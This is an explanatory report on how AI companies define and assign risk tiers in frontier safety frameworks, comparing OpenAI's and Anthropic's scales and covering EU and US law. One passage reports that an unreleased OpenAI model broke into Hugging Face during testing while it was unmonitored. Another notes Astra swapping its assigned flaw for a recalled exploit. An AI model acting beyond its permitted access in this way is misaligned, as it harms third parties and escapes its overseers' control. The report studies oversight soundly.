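# How reliable are the risk tiers in frontier AI safety frameworks?

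## What are risk tiers, and what would make them reliable?

In September 2026 OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that tier. The rating determined which safeguards Astra needed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation inside the company, encryption of the model's saved versions and monitoring of all its internal work.

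A risk tier is one of a few ordered labels, such as High or Critical, that an AI company gives a model in one domain of danger, like cyberattacks or biological weapons. The tiers are part of a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). Few people outside the company see all the evidence behind a label, so customers and regulators mostly have to trust it. Whether that trust is justified depends on whether other competent people would have given the model the same label, and on whether a model with a higher label really is more dangerous.

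*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) traces the practice to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR published a primer on the idea. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

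The approach spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced the commitments in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and the policy archive AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and it would track how close its models came to those thresholds. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Also in Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes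 AI Seoul* (2024).

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a framework by late 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. A framework does not necessarily include tiers, however. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 published policies and found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Five large developers have since published new or fuller versions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that these versions still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides.

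### From threat model to safeguards

A company assigns a risk tier near the end of a chain of judgements. It begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm with the AI model's help and by what steps. For biological weapons, the threat model might describe a small group with some scientific training that wants to make a known pathogen. Analysts, often with outside specialists, list what the group would have to do and consider where an AI model could help.

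The company uses this to derive a capability threshold, the written condition that a model must meet to enter a tier. Google DeepMind, for instance, looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a given path. For biological risks, the condition usually refers to uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause harm with the model than without it.

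The company then tests the model. It can't let a novice try to make a pathogen with the model, so it measures something related instead. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, helped novices. It also measured how well the model could automate work on acquiring pathogens, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. A company may also set an indicative threshold, which is a score on a particular test that it treats as a sign that the model may have met the capability threshold. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is immature.

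People at the company read the results, decide whether the model meets the written condition, and assign the tier. The tier calls for safeguards, which are measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do, such as refusals, monitoring, limits on access and security against theft. According to Frontier Model Forum, once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company also decides whether the safeguards make it acceptable to release the model or continue training it. A company can therefore still release a model in a high tier. OpenAI released Astra after announcing in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would at first have access for advanced cybersecurity work.

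Risk tiers use labels where a nuclear engineer would use a probability. Nuclear engineers have records of how often components fail. AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophes, so, as Frontier Model Forum explains, their risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do produce often come from consulting experts. A tier instead provides an if-then rule, which lets a company commit now to safeguards against a danger that no model yet poses and delay spending on them until they are required.

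The rule is only as reliable as the classification that triggers it. If the company puts a model one tier too low, the model may lack safeguards for the danger it poses. If the company puts it one tier too high, it spends money and time on protections it didn't need, and legitimate users such as vaccine researchers may run into unnecessary refusals and access limits.

### What a tier can rank

The Seoul commitments let a company base its thresholds on the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting. The choice matters because models ranked by one of these measures may fall in a different order when ranked by another.

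OpenAI's label for Astra ranks the model's capability. According to OpenAI, the label means that a suitably equipped Astra can find unknown security holes and develop attacks on them without human direction, even against a range of strongly defended targets. The label doesn't indicate how many people will try to misuse the model, or how many of them OpenAI will stop.

Those questions are about expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance that each one succeeds times the harm done by a success. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts with the weaker of two models, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, so they succeed once on average. The stronger model raises the chance to one in 200, but strict access limits hold the number of attempts to 100, so the average is half a success. If every success does equal harm, the stronger model belongs in the higher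 tier by capability but in the lower one by expected harm.

Meta's framework comes closer to ranking harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta rates a model Moderate, High or Critical by its potential to enable a catastrophe in the deployment Meta proposes. That deployment could be a closed service, a limited release or an open release of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The same model could therefore be placed in different tiers depending on how Meta plans to release it.

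A tier can also stand for the safeguards themselves. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined used separate terms, with a Capability Threshold marking when protections need an upgrade and Required Safeguards naming the standard that then applies. Companies do not always make this distinction in conversation, so a reader told that a model "is at" some level may not know whether the level describes the model's capabilities or its safeguards. A company can put heavy safeguards on a model of modest ability out of caution, and someone who took those safeguards as a measure of danger would overestimate how dangerous the model is.

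### Ordinal scale, reliability and validity

Measurement theory has words for what can go right or wrong with a label, and a restaurant menu is enough to explain them.

Risk tiers form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but no defined distances between them. A restaurant uses the same kind of scale when it marks its curries mild, medium and hot. A diner can infer that the hot curry is spicier than the medium one, but not that the step from medium to hot is as big as the step from mild to medium, or that hot is three times as spicy as mild. Similarly, Critical is above High, but readers can't tell from the labels alone how far above.

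Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent assessments of the same thing give the same label. If two cooks taste from one pot of curry and both label it "hot", and do so again the next day, their labels are reliable. Validity is the degree to which the label reflects what it is meant to represent, here how much the curry burns. Highly reliable labels can still be close to useless. If the cooks judge by colour, they will agree nearly every time because redness is easy to see, but they will label a harmless paprika stew "hot" and a pale curry full of green chillies "mild". Labels with poor reliability, however, cannot have high validity, because when the cooks label the same pot differently, at least one of them is wrong.

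For AI models, "the same label" can fail in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

Assessments can disagree partly because they use different tests. A company might measure hacking skill with a set of puzzles or with a simulated corporate network, and might give the model an hour or a week. If these choices change the tier, the tier reflects the test as much as the model. The natural remedy is to use more and better tests. Companies know of the problem, and seven of the 12 policies that METR compared include an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

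Tiers can also vary because companies define them differently. Two firms with equally capable models could agree on every test score and still assign different tiers. Uplift, for example, has to be measured against a baseline, and companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework compared a novice using the model with a novice using the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy at the time used a fixed 2023 baseline, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta counted only outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' models, did not already make possible. With a moving baseline like Meta's, a model can look harmless merely because a rival recently released a similar one. The Forum's report calls the resulting danger "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows, though none crosses a threshold alone. Solving this would require common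 definitions, or at least a way to translate between companies' definitions, rather than better tests.

The last source is the assessor. Two panels of experts given the same test results and the same written condition may still disagree about whether the help a model gave was "meaningful" or "significant", words that companies use in their thresholds. Clearer criteria and training on worked examples would reduce this disagreement, but nobody can measure it unless at least two groups judge the same evidence independently. When a company classifies its own models without a second opinion, its published labels don't show whether other assessors would have reached the same result.

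### What the law attaches to a tier

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, and legislators have since built on them. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit text on tiers. It sets out what providers of the most advanced models should do to meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and a company may show compliance in some other way (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, 2025).

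A company that signs the Code must define "systemic risk tiers" for the large-scale risks it identifies. The tiers must be based on capabilities, though the company may add other measures such as estimates of risk. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, unless the Code itself specifies that risk. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far.

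A company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the release or even recall the model. The judgement must include a safety margin. The reasons Samwald and colleagues give include tests that fail to draw out all that a model can do, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. In effect, they expect companies to plan for classification error. They also require a separate estimate of how probable and how severe the harm is, but they accept a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical". A company can therefore satisfy the Code with one ordinal label for what a model can do and another for how much risk it poses.

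The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes risk tiers optional. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The legislature defined how much harm counts as catastrophic (death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds), but each company decides how much capability creates that risk.

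The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with every new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a company's failure to follow its own framework. This makes the framework enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague thresholds, which are hard to breach.

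New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same wording on thresholds, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Neither state requires that companies' tiers match or that a second assessor confirm a classification.

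The law also may not enforce a company's best-known tiers. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under California's law and its public summary under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework, which is the source of Astra's Critical label, remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. California's penalty may not apply if OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

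## How do AI companies define their tiers, and how have the definitions changed?

Since May 2026, OpenAI has had two scales for dangerous capabilities. Astra's rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has the tiers High and Critical. The governance framework it wrote for regulators has Tiers 1 to 3. For biological weapons, Tier 2 repeats the wording of High, Tier 3 repeats that of Critical, and Tier 1 covers weaker help.

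The two documents set different bars for harm, though. Under the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's governance framework covers any material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its financial bar is more than a hundred times lower, yet the biological thresholds are the same. This is possible only because the thresholds describe what a model can do without specifying how many people would be hurt.

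### The current scales

OpenAI tracks three domains under its Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development.

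OpenAI's High tier requires different safeguards in different domains. In biology, it requires security against theft and protection against misuse. In cybersecurity, it requires both of these, plus protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) if OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. In self-improvement, it requires only security against theft.

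Anthropic no longer uses a single ordered set of tiers. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Only the two weapons thresholds form even a rough order. The policy does not, for example, rank the research and misalignment thresholds against each other.

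The misalignment threshold covers AI systems with a moderate capacity for subterfuge that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore cross it without becoming more capable if a company gave it more work and more permissions. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3", short for AI Safety Level 3, but only for the protections on existing models.

Other large developers have structured their tiers differently. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set one "critical capability level" in most domains, and Amazon's set a single threshold per domain. Meta had three levels and Microsoft had four, from low to critical. xAI had no graded levels. Several large developers have since published new or fuller versions, so the 2025 rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon below show the range of designs but may not match the current rules.

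| Framework | Tiers per domain | What it ranks | Whose abilities the model raises (biology) | Baseline of comparison | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Two | Capability | Novices at High, experts at Critical | Tools of 2021 for High in biology; 2024 for AI research | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development |
| OpenAI, governance framework (May 2026) | Three, with none yet for manipulation | Capability | Experts slightly at Tier 1, novices at Tier 2, experts at Tier 3 | Tools of 2021 for Tier 2 in biology | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
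| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one elsewhere | Capability, plus usage for misalignment | People with basic technical training, then well-resourced teams | AI models of 2023 for novel weapons; past pace of progress for AI research | Planned protections and a public analysis of the risk |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | One in most domains | Capability, judged by the harm it would add | Actors with low to medium resources | The situation without the model | Stronger security and a safety argument before release |
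| Meta (February 2025) | Three | Potential to enable a catastrophe in the planned deployment | Varies by scenario | Existing tools, including other companies' models | Moderate: release with safeguards. High: no release. Critical: stop development |
| Amazon (February 2025) | One | Capability | Non-experts | Public research and tools | No release without adequate safeguards |

### Which words need judgement?

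OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI does not specify how much assistance is meaningful. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen from one in 1,000 to one in 500. One assessor may call that doubling meaningful, while another points out that the novice will still almost certainly fail. The word "enables" supports the second assessor, since a model has hardly enabled someone who fails 499 times in 500, but OpenAI does not specify what success rate would count as enabling either.

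"Counterfactual" is better defined. The comparison is always with the tools of 2021, so the threshold doesn't change. But a model can meet it by giving help that free chatbots have given for years, and the gap between the 2021 baseline and current tools widens every year.

By "novice" OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which could describe a school chemistry course or a bachelor's degree. For its comparable threshold, Anthropic gives the example of an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The two companies also stop at different points in an attack. OpenAI's novice only has to create the threat. Anthropic's has to create or obtain a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and deploy it. (OpenAI's tests do go further than its definition, and cover the release of a biological agent as well as its production.)

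Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it can "significantly" help such people, but the policy doesn't quantify "significantly" either. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. The change log records no revision of the lower threshold since version 3.0, from February 2026.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows how precisely a company can define a tier. A model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the team (millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes), the number of specialists (for example, hundreds) and the damage (comparable to COVID-19 or worse). Two panels might still disagree about whether a model can "functionally substitute"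 for a specialist, but they would have the same team and the same specialist in mind.

OpenAI's cyber definitions are more loosely worded than its biological ones. A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", "including by" automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. The word "including" means a model could apparently qualify in some third way. OpenAI also gives no year for "existing", although it gives one in its biological definitions. If one model has already removed a bottleneck, an assessor could argue that the next model has nothing left to remove.

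To reach OpenAI's Critical tier, a model equipped with tools must develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) without human intervention. It must do this for flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems". "Many" could mean five systems or 500. "Hardened" presumably means more than the "reasonably hardened" of the tier below, but OpenAI defines neither term. An evaluator has to decide whether a fully patched server with default settings counts as hardened, or only a network monitored by a security team.

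OpenAI loosened the wording further in a blog post explaining Astra's rating, which said that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The original text rules out any human intervention, including a person approving a plan halfway through, which the new wording would allow. The post also omits "critical" and "all severity levels". It doesn't amend the framework, and Astra may well meet the stricter wording too, but many readers will know the threshold only from the post.

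The examples in the governance framework help a little. At Tier 2, the equivalent of High, OpenAI lists both long, stealthy campaigns and short, aggressive ones. But it also lists "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while one route into Tier 3 is "novel strategies" for attacks. Someone who sees a model use a new trick must decide whether it is a novel technique or a novel strategy, and the tier may depend on the answer.

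Google DeepMind's 2025 definitions left a different kind of judgement to the assessor. In both biology and cybersecurity, a model reached the level if its help would add expected harm "at severe scale". Assessors therefore had to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and decide how many casualties counted as severe. Two assessors who agreed about a model's abilities could still disagree about whether it reached the level because they had different estimates of the number of attackers.

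### One tier, two routes

Several of OpenAI's definitions can be met in either of two ways. For example, a model is Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole production of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention.

OpenAI would rate as Critical both a model that is an excellent scientific adviser but can't operate a laboratory robot and one that runs the robot flawlessly but only follows known recipes. The adviser is most dangerous in the hands of the few people who could act on its advice, so checking who is using it would help most. For the robot operator, controlling which equipment the model can reach may be more useful. Readers can't tell from the rating which of these dangers the company found.

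In cybersecurity, too, models with different abilities can both be Critical. One may discover zero-day flaws in bulk but have no strategic ability, while another may plan an original campaign around flaws that other people have found. OpenAI's public account of Astra follows the clause about zero-day flaws, which is more informative than the label alone. Companies could easily name the clause a model has met, as well as the tier, every time.

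OpenAI classifies a model as Critical in self-improvement if it meets either of two criteria. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is that the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist. The second, a lagging indicator, is that it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both describe roughly the same development, but the second detects it later, so the date of the classification depends on which one the assessors rely on. If they wait for the speed-up, the danger will by definition have been present for months before they classify the model as Critical.

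### How OpenAI's scale has moved

The December 2023 trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. In April 2025 the company dropped low and medium. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the change as streamlining, so that each remaining level maps to a specific commitment. The company explains in the framework's change log that the two dropped levels "were not operationally involved" in its work.

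Under OpenAI's earlier policy, Fortune (2025) reported, the company would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. Under the new policy, it can release a High model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The old limit applied to the risk a model presented, whereas the new labels apply to its capability and do not drop when the safeguards improve. OpenAI notes in the change log that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. The new system is arguably clearer, but a "High" label no longer means that OpenAI will keep a model back.

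The 2025 revision also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the rival's release, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the rival's. The safeguards required for a tier can therefore depend on what other companies do, even when the framework itself has not been revised.

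OpenAI also changed its list of domains. It now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, where they have no tiers. It split "model autonomy" in three and kept only self-improvement on the main list. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, saying that it doesn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The company said it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead.

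The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, saying that a need for wider social responses did not relieve OpenAI of its own duty. The 2023 framework had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, in the governance framework, but it calls its approach exploratory and has set no levels, so readers still can't tell how persuasive OpenAI thinks its models are.

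Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new structure was more sensible than the old one but was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. They also objected that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which makes the framework a weaker commitment than it appears. The objection is fair, because even when a tier is well defined, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk can still be a matter of opinion.

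In the 2025 text, OpenAI noted that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Astra seems to have reached Critical before that update. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 18 August, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" the framework. On 1 September, it placed Astra at Critical under the existing thresholds.

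Besides Astra, OpenAI is revising its framework because another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. The 2025 framework ties most of the safeguards for a High model to its release, but this harm occurred before any release. OpenAI now wants the framework to cover training and deployment together.

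In the meantime, OpenAI has set a new threshold outside the framework. For models "of Sol capability or higher", it requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools. Sol is another OpenAI model, so this threshold depends on comparison with a known system, whereas High and Critical depend on a written description. The new threshold is probably easier to apply inside the company, where staff can run the two models side by side, and nearly useless to anyone outside.

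Tiers may also matter less in future versions. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a particular activity. It regards full safety cases as an aspiration for now, because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

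### How Anthropic's thresholds have moved

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Its best-known label, the AI Safety Level, could at first describe either a model or the safeguards around it. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds.

In the same version, Anthropic stopped requiring stronger safeguards for a model just because it could replicate and adapt on its own. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. It had set the threshold while its understanding of the threats was still developing, and it no longer believed that such abilities, at the level it had chosen, called for ASL-3. The change may well have been right, but it lowered the safeguards required for a model with the same abilities.

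In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Its reason applies to every company's tiers: "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." A model might be close to dangerous in biology and far from it in AI research, so a single scale would put unrelated dangers at the same level.

Two months later, version 2.2 narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that they made little difference to the relevant risk. "ASL-3" therefore referred to a different security standard in June 2025 than in April.

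Anthropic's system has never had a formal threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic deferred one in version 2.2 and dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026. It therefore has no label corresponding to the Critical rating that OpenAI gave Astra, regardless of how capable its own models are at hacking.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had earlier committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Older versions listed controls for each future level, but the new one requires a "strong argument" that the risk is low.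 Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good argument may differ a lot from another's.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that a company won't follow in practice. It welcomed the new public reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

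The threshold for automated AI research has changed more than any other. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, one for automating entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found it increasingly difficult to rule out the lower level for its newest model, and its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework redefined the threshold as AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

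Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the rate at which AI itself improves. In April Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of improvement. The difference is large, since researchers can work twice as fast and still wait for the same computers. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9. Fitting two such years of progress into one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

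In July Anthropic also decided, in version 3.4, that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant because everything else has slowed down. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, so Anthropic compares the pace of research with its past pace. For novel weapons, it instead compares what happens with the model to what would happen without it. Models can also cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

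Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its edits show that a numerical definition is still imprecise if people haven't agreed on what to count.

### Comparing labels from different years

Tier labels assigned at different times are comparable only if the tier's definition stayed the same. OpenAI's definition of its Critical tier in cybersecurity did not change between April 2025 and September 2026. When OpenAI called Astra its first Critical model, it was therefore using the same written definition as for every other model it assessed in that period, though its tests may have changed.

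Comparisons with 2024 ratings are less reliable. OpenAI stopped using the low and medium tiers, so two newer models that it might have rated differently on the old scale now get no tier. A plot of the ratings over time would show no change for a while and then a jump to High, although the models may have been improving steadily. OpenAI also removed persuasion, so that series of ratings ends. If more models were rated High after 2025, readers couldn't tell from the labels whether models had become more dangerous or OpenAI had changed what it was willing to release.

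Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had learned from a year of experience with safety frameworks, and that it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases of better models. Anthropic found that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods. Threat models from 2023 were partly guesswork, and keeping a threshold that no longer matches any plausible danger would make little sense.

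A company learns most about a threshold when one of its models comes close to it, which is also when moving the threshold would save the company the most money and delay. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because of what it learned or because of what it would save. Anthropic makes this easier than most, because it publishes marked-up comparisons for most versions of its framework and requires its board to approve changes. It has also said it will try not to weaken its safety goals merely because it has failed to meet them, though this applies to its roadmap of planned protections and not to the capability thresholds.

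An AI company that changes its tier definitions could rate its next model under both the old and the new ones, with fairly little extra work. Statisticians often do something similar when they change how they calculate a price index. They publish the old and new versions side by side for a while, so that users can see how much of a jump comes from prices and how much from the method.

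## What evidence moves a model into a higher tier?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company should decide whether a model belongs in a tier. OpenAI has published much of the evidence behind one difficult case, GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity.

### The steps and who takes them

Every model covered by the framework first goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each test in advance. Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, so they use its strongest settings, the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

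Staff compile the scores in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive can be almost anything that adds evidence, such as a laboratory study or a session in which experts try to misuse the model.

The evidence can also be an assessment by an outside organisation, though OpenAI promises this only when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Those testers may have little time. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra's successor, on 26 October 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it delivered preliminary findings after four days and a final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio's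 most consequential finding was that an early version, running without OpenAI's separate filters, rarely refused one kind of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. Outside testing can therefore change the model a company releases even if it doesn't change the model's tier.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasoning, but may redact them.

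Only the early steps follow fixed rules. Every covered model is tested against thresholds that OpenAI sets beforehand, and the results go to the group. No score automatically puts a model in a tier. If a model stays below its indicative thresholds, the group "may" conclude that it is neither High nor Critical. If it crosses some of them, the group weighs that against everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI calls this "holistic judgment". This is sensible because a rigid rule would force the company to act on a test it knew to be broken, but it leaves room for assessors to disagree.

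In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind this work, in July. But OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI classified Astra in two stages. Based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical classification. Without waiting for confirmation, it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August OpenAI reported that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still on hold.

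The framework has a stricter guideline for a Critical model: OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI halted only part of the work, though arguably the guideline did not apply yet because OpenAI had not classified the model. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. By the time it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it had judged its new safeguards sufficient for release.

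Two days after the confirmation, OpenAI published the details in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's tests and safeguards.

The most striking score in the card, Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, is weak evidence. The test consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it. It has five attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack, and one full success is enough for full marks. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. Even without this contamination, the score would be weak evidence about zero-day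 attacks because every flaw in the test was already known.

OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model from July, which the company had rated High. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Those two discoveries are arguably better evidence for a Critical rating than the score, because the exercise only required attacks on known flaws.

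Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets inspired by software in OpenAI's own systems. All but one of the flaws in them were previously unknown. Astra broke 10 of the targets and Sol broke one.

The strongest evidence comes from two trials on real software, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts monitored the trials for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

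| Evidence | Outcome | Words of the Critical definition it supports | What it leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws | 100% | "functional" exploits | Any zero-day; any program but V8; ability without recall from training |
| 20 recent flaws | Far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, with two new flaws found | "functional zero-day exploits" | Any program but V8 |
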